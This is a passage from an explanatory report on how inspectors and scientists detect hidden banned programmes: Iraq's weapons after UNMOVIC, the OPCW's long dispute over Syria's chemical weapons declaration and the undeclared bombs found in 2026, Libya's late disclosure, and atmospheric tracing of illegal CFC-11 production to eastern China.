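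UNMOVIC's own retrospective, *Summary of the compendium of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes* (2006), is broadly consistent with these findings. It credits inspectors with overseeing the destruction of Iraq's declared chemical, biological and missile programmes, and with monitoring that essentially kept them from being revived while inspectors were present. The full compendium adds that monitoring gave assurance that Iraq had stopped making chemical weapons in 1991. It says banned missile work resumed in the years when inspectors were away.

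### Proving a negative

UNMOVIC concluded that proving nothing remains is in many cases "a mission impossible" for an inspected country. Once Iraq had given false information, almost nothing it produced could remove the suspicion that there was more. The commission contrasted this with South Africa and Libya, which admitted their past programmes and invited inspectors in. Another difference was that South Africa still had uranium to measure, while inspectors in Iraq had to draw conclusions from stained soil and melted metal.

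The inspectors had good reason to distrust Iraq, which had forged documents and lied about what people did and what buildings were for. If UNSCOM had accepted Iraq's first declarations, it would have missed the anthrax programme and believed that VX had never left the laboratory. Much of what the world learned about these programmes before 2003 came from inspectors who did not accept Iraq's account.

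Iraq distrusted the inspectors too. Its officials complained that inspectors would ask for more whatever Iraq did, and that the real purpose of the inspections was to keep sanctions in place. They also accused UNSCOM of spying, and Conetta cites reputable reports that information from inspections had reached foreign intelligence agencies.

Iraq's lies justified ignoring its assurances, but they did not show how many weapons it had left. Iraqi officials had lied to hide past programmes and, in the case of the dumped anthrax, because they feared their own president. They could have had both motives even if no weapons remained. By early 2003, inspections of the places inspectors could now enter were better evidence of current stocks, and the search for chemical and biological weapons had turned up only a handful of empty warheads.

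## Syria: a decade of unresolved gaps and the weapons found in 2026

Inspectors in Iraq kept long lists of missing bombs and agent, but searchers found no usable arsenal after the invasion. Inspectors in Syria kept a similar list for a decade. Rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, and in May 2026 inspectors found dozens of chemical bombs and rockets that his government had never declared. The new government has opened sites and archives, so outsiders can compare what inspectors suspected under Assad's hostile government with what they found after it fell.

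### What Syria declared and handed over

On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin struck Ghouta, an area of suburbs and farmland outside Damascus. Britain puts the death toll at more than 1,400. Arab News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* recounts that the United States threatened air strikes and that Syria agreed to give up its chemical weapons under pressure from Washington and Moscow. On 14 September, Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the treaty's verification body in The Hague, then had to check what Syria declared.

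Syria listed about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and about 1,230 unfilled munitions. It said it had chemical weapons at 26 locations, according to the Associated Press (2026). Only about 20 tonnes of the chemicals was finished agent, all of it mustard. Most of the rest was ingredients, because Syrian forces mixed their sarin shortly before using it. One of sarin's two main components is isopropanol, an ordinary industrial alcohol. A hidden sarin capability could therefore consist of empty bomb casings in one place and drums of chemicals in another.

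Ships had carried the declared chemicals out of the port of Latakia by June 2014. An American crew neutralised the most dangerous ones at sea, and plants in several countries destroyed the rest. All the declared chemicals removed in 2014 have now been destroyed, according to the May 2026 edition of the OPCW's monthly report, *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). Inspectors have also verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria had declared by then.

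These figures cover only what Syria declared, a limit that governments argued about for years. On 11 December 2020 Fernando Arias, then the OPCW's director-general, told the Security Council that Syria's declaration could not "be considered accurate and complete", the OPCW's equivalent of "correct and complete". Syria and its allies replied that inspectors had confirmed the destruction of all the stocks by 2014, according to the United Nations' *Syria’s Chemical Weapons Declaration Cannot Be Considered Accurate, Complete*. The declared stocks had been destroyed, but that did not show whether Syria had declared everything.

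### How the assessment team worked

In April 2014 the OPCW set up the Declaration Assessment Team, a small group of specialists, to examine Syria's declaration. The team took samples at declared sites, interviewed people who had worked in the programme, requested documents and compared the results with the declaration. It recorded each discrepancy as an "outstanding issue" and asked the Syrian authorities to explain it. The two sides also met for rounds of consultations, the 22nd of which lasted from 14 to 23 October 2019, according to the United Nations' *Letter dated 30 December 2019 from the Secretary-General* (2019).

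Samples mattered because Syria could not easily alter them. Sarin breaks down fairly quickly, but it leaves isopropyl methylphosphonic acid, a compound that lasts much longer and has hardly any other source. A trace on a wall or in a drain can therefore show that somebody handled sarin in a building that officials say they never used for it. But inspectors cannot work out the quantity from a trace, just as they could not from the soil at Iraq's VX dump sites.

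When Syria accepted that it had left something out, it amended its declaration. In July 2014, for example, it added a facility for producing ricin, a poison from castor beans. It said it had disposed of all the ricin before joining the treaty, which was another claim of destruction that no inspectors had witnessed. By October 2024 Syria had amended its declaration 20 times.

The amendments could indicate either good faith or concealment. States are expected under the treaty to correct mistakes, and officials working during a civil war would make many. But a state that admits things only when inspectors confront it with evidence would also produce a long series of amendments, as Iraq did with VX.

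The running tally of issues is just as hard to interpret. By the end of 2020 the team had raised 22 issues and closed three, leaving 19 open. By 2024 it had raised 26 and closed seven, again leaving 19 open. Some issues might reflect poor paperwork and others a whole production line. The OPCW was concerned about the content of the 19, which involved "large quantities" of agent and munitions that Syria might not have declared or that inspectors could not verify.

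### Where the evidence contradicted Syria

Syria had declared one plant as a chemical weapons production facility but said it had never used the plant to make weapons. In 2020 Arias said the team's samples and other material indicated that workers had produced nerve agent there, filled weapons with it, or both. The OPCW asked Syria to declare the types and amounts of agent, but Syria did not.

Counting sites would not have revealed this possible lie, because the plant was on the list. Syria had left out the plant's output, so nobody could tell whether the chemicals shipped out in 2014 were all that Syria had produced.

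Another issue arose from samples that the team took in September 2020 from large storage containers at a declared site. Laboratories found an undiluted chemical warfare agent in the samples. Arias told the Security Council in 2021 that this might mean Syria had not declared all its production. A faint residue can come from another building as dust on a boot or a vehicle, but that is a less likely explanation for undiluted agent in a bulk container. The finding is still weak evidence of quantity, because a nearly empty container does not show how often it was filled.

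The team also asked about aerial bombs. Syria said it had converted about 2,000 chemical bombs to conventional use before it joined the treaty, and had then used or destroyed them. Reuters reported in 2017 that inspectors could not account for these bombs. Syria's explanation was plausible, because Iraq had presented documents showing that it had converted thousands of empty shells in the same way. But a converted bomb leaves almost nothing to inspect after it explodes, so the same explanation would also be convenient for an official who wanted to hide bombs.

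The most serious evidence came from outside the declaration process. In March and April 2017, three years after the last declared chemicals had left Syria, sarin attacks hit Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun, two towns in rebel-held territory. OPCW investigators concluded that the Syrian government was responsible for the attacks on Ltamenah, and a joint team from the OPCW and the United Nations concluded the same for Khan Shaykhun. If they were right, Syria had either kept sarin ingredients in 2014 or made more afterwards, and either way its declaration was false. Nobody had found the store, but the inference did not depend on finding it.

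### Replies from Damascus and Moscow

Assad's government denied using chemical weapons and said it had given up its whole programme. In 2021 it refused a visa to the assessment team's lead technical expert and asked the OPCW to send someone else. The OPCW would not let an inspected state choose its inspectors, and the team held no full round of consultations in Syria for more than two years.

During that dispute, in July 2021, Syria reported that an air strike had destroyed two gas cylinders that were evidence from a 2018 attack on the town of Douma. Inspectors had examined the cylinders and told Syria not to open or move them without permission. The strike had hit a site about 60 kilometres from where inspectors had last seen them.

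In July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council, a group of member states that supervises the organization's work, gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities where it had made and stored the weapons used at Ltamenah, declare all the chemical weapons it still held, and resolve every outstanding issue. Syria did none of these. In April 2021 the full membership suspended several of Syria's rights, the OPCW reports.

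Russia, Assad's main ally, blamed the inspectors. It did so again in September 2026, when its delegate told the Security Council that for more than ten years the OPCW's staff had politicised the issue and "artificially" prolonged it to put pressure on Syria, and that everyone could have settled it much earlier (United Nations, *The situation in the Middle East*, 2026).

The complaint is partly right about incentives, because an open file keeps a government under suspicion and inspectors can always ask another question. Iraq had made the same complaint about UNSCOM. But the complaint does not explain why Syria kept out the person best placed to resolve the technical questions, or why it moved cylinders that it had agreed to leave alone. An honest government would have had strong reasons to get through the list quickly.

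### After the fall of Assad

Ahmed al-Sharaa's government took power in December 2024 and promised to cooperate. OPCW teams began visiting Syria in March 2025, and in June a new Office of Special Missions took over the work of the Declaration Assessment Team. By January 2026 the OPCW had restored a continuous presence there, according to Global Issues' *Syria signals renewed cooperation on chemical weapons destruction* (2026).

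Assad had declared 26 sites, but the new office had far more to check, because the OPCW has information that over 100 others may have played some part in the programme. The OPCW also stopped using the old declaration as a starting point. The OPCW (2026) has begun reassessing the programme's full extent, with a complete inventory of sites, equipment and munitions. This is closer to what inspectors did with South Africa's uranium, where they reconstructed production themselves, than to the earlier method of correcting Syria's account one question at a time.

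By April 2026 the teams had visited more than 20 locations, taken 19 samples and interviewed former chemical weapons experts in several rounds. They had concluded that at least four of the locations might be sites that Syria should have declared.

Teams collected over 6,000 documents in 2025. Syrian officials handed over 34 sealed boxes of documents on 15 January 2026 and another three, which held more than 7,500 pages, on 4 March. By April the OPCW had counted more than 50,000 pages. Its staff must register each document and check it against the 19 open issues. The OPCW warned that few people know the Syrian file well enough to do this. In October Syria's foreign minister, Asaad al-Shaibani, put the total at more than 100,000 official documents, according to Xinhua's *وزير خارجية سوريا يعلن تدمير 42 قنبلة جوية كيميائية خلال أغسطس الماضي* (2026). He added that the old government had hidden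 or destroyed other records.

Sampling also raised new questions. In August 2025 inspectors sampled decaying buried barrels, and laboratories found a chemical warfare agent and one of its breakdown products. In January 2026 the team took four more samples from the same barrels, and these contained a second agent. The OPCW has not named either agent in its monthly reports.

Evidence can be lost even when a government cooperates. In late January a team travelled to the Aleppo area to inspect storage containers for chemical ingredients and 75 undeclared cylinders. The inspectors found more than a dozen large containers and took eight samples from them, but they found no cylinders. Syrian officials told them the next day that someone had removed the cylinders and reportedly destroyed them at a local scrapyard, according to Rev's *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26* (2026), a transcript of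 a Security Council debate. The Syrian army opened an investigation.

Nobody can now establish what the cylinders held. After 13 years of war, either a scrap dealer who wanted the metal or an officer who wanted to get rid of evidence could plausibly be responsible. The effect on the material balance is the same as that of Iraq's unilateral destruction. The new government had reported the cylinders itself, which suggests that it was not trying to hide them, but inspectors still have to record 75 cylinders that they never saw.

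Poor security also delayed the work. On 17 March 2026 OPCW staff left Syria after UN security officials warned of credible threats against several locations. Interviews and visits planned through April did not take place. Syria's ambassador to the United Nations, Ibrahim Olabi, has told the Security Council that Israeli attacks completely stopped search and destruction work at other times.

### The bombs and rockets of May 2026

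A team returned at the beginning of May and visited several high-priority sites near the northern coast and in central Syria, none of which Assad had declared. There it found dozens of chemical munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets, as well as chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the United Nations' disarmament chief, called the find "momentous" at a Security Council meeting on 4 June, according to the UN's summary, *‘Momentous Discovery’ Marks ‘Major Leap Forward’ in Accountability for Syria’s Chemical Weapons*. Inspectors recognised the rockets as the type that struck Ghouta in 2013. The bombs were of the type that fell on Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun, Hammoud (2026) reported in *Syria moves to destroy chemical weapons remnants, pursue accountability* for SANA, Syria's state news agency.

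The find came 14 months after the visits had begun, although the government was helping. This should affect how much anyone reads into a search that finds nothing. Suppose there are 100 suspected sites and weapons at five of them, and that inspectors choose 20 at random. The chance that they miss all five is:

80/100 × 79/99 × 78/98 × 77/97 × 76/96 ≈ 0.32

About a third of the time, inspectors choosing sites at random would visit 20 sites and leave with the false impression that there were no weapons, even if they never overlooked anything at a site they entered. Real inspectors do better because they choose sites by the strength of the evidence, but they had much less evidence to go on until the boxes of documents and the former staff became available. Syria's delegate credited Syrian experts with a leading role in the discovery, and by then Syria had assisted 32 visits.

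In June the new government amended the declaration it had inherited, adding a production facility, a chemical used to make nerve agents, and empty chemical munitions. It also declared two sites, at Al-Qutayfa near Damascus and at Homs, for storing the material it had found. The declaration had previously listed 27 production facilities, so Syria had had at least 28.

According to the American delegate, the munitions inspectors found in May were empty M4000 aerial bombs and Volcano rockets. The treaty classes these as Category 3 weapons, a category that covers unfilled munitions and devices for releasing agent. They show that Assad's forces kept the means of delivering sarin, but not that any sarin remained. The newly declared nerve-agent ingredient comes closer to showing that, but the public statements include neither its name nor the amount.

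The find also left almost all of the missing bombs unaccounted for. Inspectors verified 42 bombs. Even if all 42 came from the 2,000 that Syria claimed to have converted, they would make up only about 2 per cent of that total. The rest may have exploded as conventional bombs, as Syria said, or as chemical ones, or they may still be hidden in an unopened tunnel.

### What inspectors had destroyed by November 2026

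In August an OPCW team confirmed that the stored munitions matched the new declaration and verified the irreversible destruction of the 42 bombs, the first time since 2014 that the OPCW had verified the destruction of chemical munitions in Syria. The inspection showed that the June amendment was correct, but not that it was complete.

The OPCW's new head, Sabrina Dallafior, gave the most recent account to the annual conference of member states on 24 November. Ibrahim (2026) reported for SANA, in *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*, that she again gave the figure of 42 bombs. In early November, a team had also identified what it believed to be equipment for making or using chemical weapons.

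The status of the rockets is less clear. On 3 September the American delegate told the Security Council that inspectors were in Syria to verify the destruction of both bombs and rockets, but Nakamitsu confirmed only the bombs. On 23 November Syria's emergencies minister, Raed al-Saleh, announced the destruction of a "first chemical missile", according to SANA's French-language report, *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques* (Shatta, 2026). "Missile" may refer to a rocket or be a loose translation for one of the bombs.

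| Item | Position at the latest report |
|---|---|
| 42 aerial bombs | Declared in June 2026; destruction verified in August |
| Rockets of the Ghouta type | Found in May; the number destroyed is unclear |
| Chemical for making nerve agents | Declared in June; in storage in September |
| Buried barrels | Laboratories found two chemical warfare agents |
| 75 cylinders near Aleppo | Reportedly scrapped before inspectors arrived |
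| Equipment identified in November | Believed to be for producing or using chemical weapons |
| Issues with the original declaration | 19 of 26 still open in September |

Some of the finds may be too dangerous to move. In October 2025 the Executive Council allowed inspectors and Syria to destroy weapons quickly on the spot in exceptional cases. This also destroys evidence that prosecutors may need to prove who ordered the attacks, so the OPCW has made preserving evidence a condition of its destruction plans. Kelley's rule against destroying evidence before analysing it is hard to follow when a munition is decaying. Delay also carries a risk of theft, which experts raised in Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*.

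### Whose weapons were they?

Britain's delegate called the May find further proof that Assad had actively deceived the world, and France's said it was "only just beginning to reveal the extent" of the hidden programme. Russia told its colleagues to "cool their ardour".

In September Russia set out its reasons. It said that armed groups had controlled much of Syria during the war and that some had used toxic chemicals. It argued that Islamic State fighters had enough skill to make chemical weapons, citing attacks on the town of Marea in September 2015. Russia said that attributing the new finds to the former government required clear, verifiable evidence, which it had not seen. It also objected to fast on-site destruction as a dangerous precedent, and criticised the Breath of Freedom task force, in which seven countries help Syria deal with the remnants, for working outside the OPCW.

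Part of this is reasonable. OPCW investigators concluded that Islamic State had used chemical weapons, so a drum of chemicals from a looted depot would not show who last owned it. Syria's new rulers also fought Assad, benefit from his disgrace, and control the sites and the documents. Inspectors who receive 37 boxes from one party to a civil war should ask whether any boxes are missing and what was in them.

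The argument is much weaker for the bombs. They are made for aircraft, which the rebel groups did not have in any useful number, and their type matches remains from attacks that investigators had attributed to the Syrian air force years before the find. The thousands of pages recovered with them can also be checked against samples taken between 2014 and 2024, while Assad was in power, so the new government could not have arranged the results. The 2020 finding about the supposedly unused plant also rests on evidence gathered under Assad.

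Russia nevertheless welcomed the new government's cooperation and the Executive Council's decision, made by consensus on 9 July 2026, to restore Syria's rights. In May, the OPCW had reported that Syria had completed none of the three measures set as conditions in 2020. But member states had changed the test the previous November, allowing the council to weigh "any progress made" instead of waiting for every issue to be resolved. They declared that this set no precedent. The council based its decision on Syria's conduct, and 19 questions about the country's declaration remained open.

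### Libya's second declaration

Libya had earlier left weapons out of its declaration even though it disarmed by choice. Muammar Gaddafi gave up his weapons programmes at the end of 2003 in exchange for better relations with the West. Libya joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in early 2004, declared about 25 tonnes of mustard and crushed more than 3,000 unfilled bombs under inspection. American and British experts helped.

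Rebels overthrew Gaddafi in 2011. That November the new government told the OPCW that it had found more chemical weapons. Inspectors visited in January 2012 and confirmed a further stock of mustard and several hundred munitions, mostly artillery shells. The stock was small compared with the one Libya had declared in 2004. Gaddafi's officials may have kept it deliberately, or may have lost track of some old shells, as Iraq did with its rockets.

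Libya gave its inspectors none of the trouble that Syria did, and nothing in its conduct in 2004 pointed to the missing shells. Cooperation is evidence of honesty, but a cooperative state can still submit an incomplete declaration, and the gap in Libya's went unnoticed for seven years.

### What inspectors could have learned under Assad

Inspectors discovered that Syria's declaration was false before the government changed. By the end of 2020, they had samples that contradicted it, and investigators had linked the air force to sarin attacks that a fully disarmed Syria could not have carried out. In the earlier formula, p was already close to 1, because a search that finds nothing cannot cancel such evidence. Further visits to declared buildings would have added little.

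They could also work out roughly what kinds of items were missing. Fragments from attack sites identified the bombs, residues identified the agents, and the gap of 2,000 bombs suggested what to ask about next. But they could not establish how many weapons remained, or where, without someone searching the right sites.

The OPCW's decision of September 2013 already gave inspectors the legal right to visit any site in Syria that a member state identified as part of the chemical weapons programme, with narrow exceptions. The Chemical Weapons Convention also allows any member to demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of another, but no state has ever done so. Governments may have judged that a refusal would only confirm what they already believed, or that finding nothing in an emptied building would help Assad. Inspectors would also have had to cross a war zone with an escort from the government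 they suspected.

A challenge inspection could still have made a big difference if a foreign government had known about one of the sites where bombs were found in May 2026. A team sent there in 2018 could have found the bombs or been refused entry, and a refusal would have strengthened the case against Syria. But nobody could have found these sites by working through the list of suspected sites from The Hague. Inspectors reached them after interviewing former staff and gaining access to the old archive, and Assad's government controlled access to both while it was in power.

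Nearly two years after the change of government, 19 issues were still open, minefields blocked some sites, and officials had destroyed records that might have settled some of them. Arms Control Today's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* quotes Nakamitsu calling for inspections at more sites. China's delegate wanted the case closed quickly so that Syria could spend its money on rebuilding. Dallafior has said that the aim is to return Syria to normal treatment within the OPCW, and her staff and the Syrian government are drawing up plans to do so. The plans will have to specify which of the 19 issues still need an answer, because some of the people and records that could provide one are gone.

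## CFC-11: detecting banned production from the air

Scientists needed no one's permission to discover that factories were still making CFC-11, an ozone-destroying gas, whereas inspectors found Syria's hidden bombs only after a new government opened sites and archives to them. Some of every batch of CFC-11 escapes into the air, where it lasts for about half a century and winds spread it around the world. An air sample from a mountain in Hawaii can therefore contain gas from an undeclared factory.

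### What the ban covers

Manufacturers used CFC-11 mainly to blow the bubbles in insulating foam, and also in spray cans and cooling equipment. Sunlight breaks CFC-11 apart in the stratosphere, the layer of air that starts roughly 10 kilometres up, and the chlorine this releases destroys ozone. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, required developed countries to stop producing CFCs by 1996 and developing countries by 2010, except for a few essential uses.

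Each government reports its own production to the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's office in the United Nations Environment Programme. The treaty has no inspectorate. Weapons inspectors would have had to start from those reports, but atmospheric scientists could estimate emissions without them and then compare the estimates with the reports. Total reported production had been close to zero since 2006.

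Emissions continued after production ended because the gas was still leaking slowly from old foam and cooling equipment. This stock, which scientists call the "bank", held about 1.42 million tonnes in 2008. As it empties, emissions should fall a little every year, so a sustained rise would be hard to explain unless someone was making more.

### Calculating emissions from the air

The calculation is a material balance for the whole atmosphere. Let B be the tonnes of CFC-11 in the air and E the tonnes that people emit in a year. Sunlight destroys a fixed share of the gas each year, 1/τ, where τ is the average lifetime of a molecule in years. The amount in the air changes by what comes in minus what the sunlight destroys:

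dB/dt = E − B/τ

Rearranging gives the emissions:

E = dB/dt + B/τ

Scientists measure B as a concentration in parts per trillion, the number of CFC-11 molecules in every trillion molecules of air. The atmosphere contains about 1.77 × 10²⁰ moles of air (a mole is a unit for counting molecules), so one part per trillion is 1.77 × 10⁸ moles of CFC-11. At 137 grams a mole, that is roughly 24,000 tonnes. The true figure is nearer 23,000 tonnes because the concentration is lower in the upper atmosphere.

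The measurements behind the discovery came mostly from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). Its staff and partners fill pairs of flasks about once a week at 12 remote sites, including Greenland and the South Pole, when the wind blows from a clean direction. Measurements from the two flasks in a pair typically agree to within 0.25 parts per trillion, or 0.1 per cent.

Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, reported that the concentration fell by 2.1 parts per trillion a year from 2002 to 2012. That was 0.85 per cent a year, which implies an average level of about 247 parts per trillion. From 2014 to 2018 the average level was about 232 and the fall only about 0.5 per cent a year, or 1.16 parts per trillion. With the lifetime of 57.5 years that the team used in its main calculation,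 the equation gives:

| | 2002–2012 | 2014–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Gas in the air, B | 5.68 million tonnes | 5.34 million tonnes |
| Destroyed each year, B/τ | 99,000 tonnes | 93,000 tonnes |
| Change each year, dB/dt | −48,000 tonnes | −27,000 tonnes |
| Emissions each year, E | 51,000 tonnes | 66,000 tonnes |

The published figures are close to these. Montzka and colleagues used a model with separate boxes for the air of the two hemispheres and for the stratosphere, and estimated 54,000 tonnes a year for 2002 to 2012 and 67,000 for 2014 to 2016. The increase was 13,000 tonnes a year, give or take 5,000. (Here and below, the margin is one standard deviation, so the true value should fall inside it about two times in three.)

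There is a shortcut for the increase. If the concentration had been falling by 2 parts per trillion a year and now falls by 1.5, about the same amount of sunlight-driven loss is going on as before, so the difference must come from extra emissions:

0.5 × 23,000 = 11,500 tonnes a year

The lifetime, τ, is the least certain number in the equation. Estimates run from 43 to 67 years, and the 2002–2012 emissions in the table fall from 84,000 tonnes at the shortest lifetime to 36,000 at the longest. That range is too wide to check a government's total to within a few thousand tonnes. The increase between the two periods is much more certain. It is about 14,000 to 16,000 tonnes for any lifetime in the range, because an error in τ shifts the emissions in both periods by nearly the same amount. A treaty body looking for cheating can therefore learn more from a change in the trend than from the total.

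### Wind, old foam or new production

Weather could in principle slow the fall in CFC-11 concentration even without new emissions. If less air moved between the lower atmosphere and the stratosphere, sunlight would destroy less CFC-11. Winds in the stratosphere were unusual in those years, and a strong El Niño (a warming of the tropical Pacific that disturbs weather worldwide) occurred in 2015 and 2016.

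Montzka and colleagues tested this with atmospheric models driven by observed winds. When they held emissions constant after 2012, the simulated concentration fell faster than the real one. The weather explained part of the slowdown, perhaps as much as half of the apparent increase in emissions, but not all of it. Scientists later corrected for the winds more thoroughly, using two models and measurements from two global networks. They estimated that annual emissions rose by 13,000 ± 7,000 tonnes between 2008–2012 and 2014–2018, so the weather had mattered less than the first paper's upper estimate.

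The difference in CFC-11 concentration between the hemispheres also suggested that emissions had risen. Most CFC-11 is emitted in the northern hemisphere, and air takes about a year to mix across the equator, so the north always has slightly more of the gas. After 2012 that difference grew by half, and none of the simulations with constant emissions produced such an increase.

The other observation came from the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii. In autumn, some of the air there arrives from eastern Asia, carrying industrial gases such as the refrigerant HCFC-22 and the solvent dichloromethane. The levels of those two gases rose and fell together every autumn from 2009 on, but CFC-11 started to rise and fall with them only after 2012. The winds had been bringing Asian pollution to Hawaii throughout, and it now contained extra CFC-11.

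Old foam was the remaining innocent explanation. Demolition crews break up insulation and release the gas in it, so a wave of demolition could raise emissions without any new production. The numbers make this unlikely. Emissions of 54,000 tonnes from a bank of 1.42 million in 2008 are a leak of 3.8 per cent a year. If nobody had refilled the bank, seven years at that rate would have reduced it to about 1.04 million tonnes, and emissions of 67,000 tonnes would then be a leak of 6.4 per cent:

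67,000 / 1,040,000 ≈ 0.064

Old foam could explain the rise in emissions only if foam all over the world had started leaking much faster within a few years. If demolition were the cause, emissions should have risen first in the developed countries that installed most of this foam in the 1970s, but US emissions fell between 2008 and 2014. Some factories produce CFC-11 by accident while making other chemicals, but the team expected the amounts to be small and thought the factories would capture most of it.

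That left unreported new production as the remaining explanation, which the paper calls "inconsistent with" the agreed phase-out. Ross Salawitch, an atmospheric scientist at the University of Maryland who was not involved in the study, told the Associated Press (2018) that it was "rogue production".

### Tracing the gas to eastern China

The air that reaches remote stations is well mixed, which makes them good for measuring global totals but poor at locating a source. To locate one, scientists need a station close enough to catch plumes before they disperse. Two such stations, Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma on a small Japanese island, were downwind of China.

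Both stations measure the air many times a day. When the wind comes off the open ocean, the readings settle at a clean baseline, and when it comes from an industrial region, they jump. For each reading, a computer model uses weather data to trace the air back over the previous days and find which areas it crossed near the ground. If air from Shandong, a coastal province south-east of Beijing, regularly arrives with extra CFC-11 and air from the Korean mainland does not, Shandong must be emitting more. With thousands of readings, scientists can calculate the map of emissions that best reproduces all the jumps, a procedure called inversion.

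Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, estimated that emissions from eastern mainland China were 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, give or take 3,000. Most of the increase came from around Shandong and Hebei. The team found no significant increase from any other country in eastern Asia, or from other parts of the world where stations could have detected one.

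They attributed at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise to this region. The range comes largely from two estimates of the global increase over the same years, 17,000 and 11,000 tonnes. The region's increase of 7,000 tonnes is 41 per cent of the first and 64 per cent of the second. The range is a minimum because the two stations detect emissions only from the eastern part of the country, where about 35 per cent of the population lives.

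Adcock, Ashfold and colleagues, in *Investigation of East Asian emissions of CFC-11 using atmospheric observations in Taiwan*, checked the result with different samples and a different calculation. They collected 135 canisters of air on the coast of Taiwan over five springs, from 2014 to 2018, when the wind usually blows from the mainland. On average the air held 3 per cent more CFC-11 than the air at Mauna Loa. The extra CFC-11 came along with other industrial gases whose Chinese emissions other researchers had already estimated, so the team could scale from one gas to another:

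CFC-11 emissions = emissions of the other gas × ratio of extra molecules × ratio of molecular weights

For example, China emitted about 134,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 in 2016. If every 100 extra molecules of HCFC-22 had arrived with nine extra molecules of CFC-11, which are 1.59 times as heavy, the answer would be:

134,000 × 0.09 × 1.59 ≈ 19,000 tonnes

Averaging over four gases, Adcock and colleagues estimated emissions of 19,000 tonnes a year, give or take 5,000. They estimated that annual emissions had risen by 7,000 tonnes since 2008–2011, the same increase the Korean and Japanese stations had given, but with a wider margin of 5,000. The agreement is reassuring, but the two estimates are only partly independent, because the emission figures for two of the four gases came from measurements at Gosan, the Korean station. Two published estimates of China's emissions of dichloromethane, one of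 the other gases, differed by more than 40 per cent. The team had no samples of its own from before 2014 and relied on earlier studies for those years.

### Factories, officials and the fall in emissions

In July 2018, two months after the first paper came out, the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, reported that 18 companies in ten Chinese provinces had confirmed to its investigators that they used CFC-11 to make foam. The flask measurements could not have provided this evidence, which suggested what the gas was for and who was buying it.

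The motive was probably economic. Adcock and colleagues mention a suggestion that HCFC-141b, the legal substitute, had become harder to get just as demand for building insulation was growing. A foam maker short of HCFC-141b could go back to CFC-11, which worked well and whose recipe was well known in the trade.

China inspected its own industry in late 2018 and 2019 and found only small amounts of illegal production. Chinese officials argued that these amounts could not explain what the stations had measured. Their argument had some merit, since the scientists attributed only about half of the global rise to eastern China. But small workshops can hide or close before inspectors arrive, so the inspections were weak evidence that little illegal production existed.

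China also announced tougher enforcement, and the emissions fell. Eastern China emitted about 5,000 tonnes in 2019, 10,000 less than the average for 2014–2017 and slightly below the level before the rise. Global emissions fell by 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to 52,000. Eastern China accounted for roughly 60 per cent of the global decline, give or take 30 percentage points.

This fall is also the best evidence that the earlier rise was real. If a faulty model or a run of unusual winds had produced the rise, its separate signs would be unlikely to disappear together. The difference between the hemispheres fell back from 2.9 to 2.1 parts per trillion. At Mauna Loa, CFC-11 stopped varying in step with the other industrial gases in the autumn of 2019, even though those gases still varied together and the winds still came from Asia. These changes came before the pandemic slowed the economy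 in 2020.

The scientists' contribution to the fall is harder to establish. Producers make CFC-11 from carbon tetrachloride, and often make another banned gas, CFC-12, in the same process. Emissions of carbon tetrachloride and CFC-12 from eastern China were higher than expected after 2013 and dropped one to two years before those of CFC-11. Production therefore seems to have declined during 2017 and 2018, and some of the decline may have preceded publication of the findings in May 2018. NOAA scientists had already described the puzzling slowdown at conferences in 2016, which may have contributed, but so may a local crackdown on polluting workshops or a better supply of the legal substitute. The scientists who measured the decline tentatively credit timely reporting and the action that followed in China.

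If production had kept emissions at their 2002–2016 average, it would have added about 300 parts per trillion of chlorine to the air by 2100. Because production stopped early, the unreported output up to 2019 should add less than 60, as long as the factories stay closed.

### What the air could not reveal

Detection was slow. Emissions began to rise in 2013 at the latest, but the paper showing the increase appeared in 2018 and the map pointing to Shandong and Hebei in 2019. By then, production was probably in decline. Much of the delay is unavoidable because scientists need several years of data to distinguish a rise in emissions from measurement error and unusual weather. Measurement error alone makes the estimate of global emissions for any single year uncertain by 1,500 to 3,000 tonnes, and unusual winds can distort estimates for three to five years at a time.

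Emissions are also a poor guide to how much CFC-11 was produced. About 4 to 10 per cent of the gas escapes while it is being made. Blowing it into foam releases a further share, from about 4 per cent for refrigerator insulation to a quarter or even half for foam sprayed onto walls. The rest stays in the foam. If a quarter of the gas escaped straight away, an extra 13,000 tonnes of emissions would mean that factories had produced 52,000 tonnes, and if half escaped, 26,000.

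More careful estimates of unreported production range from 25,000 to 100,000 tonnes a year between 2013 and 2018. That is about half to twice the legal production that developing countries reported at its peak in the late 1990s, which was under 50,000 tonnes a year. The illegal production may have added between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes to the world's bank by the start of 2020. EIA (2021) still listed the scale of the emissions and the size of the bank among the unknowns.

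A more careful producer could have stayed below the threshold altogether. Suppose a single plant made 10,000 tonnes a year, lost 4 per cent in production, and sold the rest for refrigerators, where another 4 per cent escaped:

10,000 × 0.04 + 9,600 × 0.04 ≈ 780 tonnes

That amount is well within the uncertainty of the global total for one year. A station a few hundred kilometres downwind might detect it, if there was one. Atmospheric monitoring works for CFC-11 because people usually make it to put into products that leak. Gas in sealed cylinders would leave no trace in the air until someone opened them, and monitoring would then detect its use rather than its production.

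The CFC-11 that producers put into foam will eventually escape. In a scenario with moderate unreported production, the world's bank of CFC-11 would release about 980,000 tonnes between 2025 and 2100, an average of some 13,000 tonnes a year. Better handling of old foam and equipment could cut emissions by up to half. Scientists looking for new production in the 2030s will have to subtract leaks from a bank of unknown size, some of it in buildings with illegal insulation that nobody has recorded.

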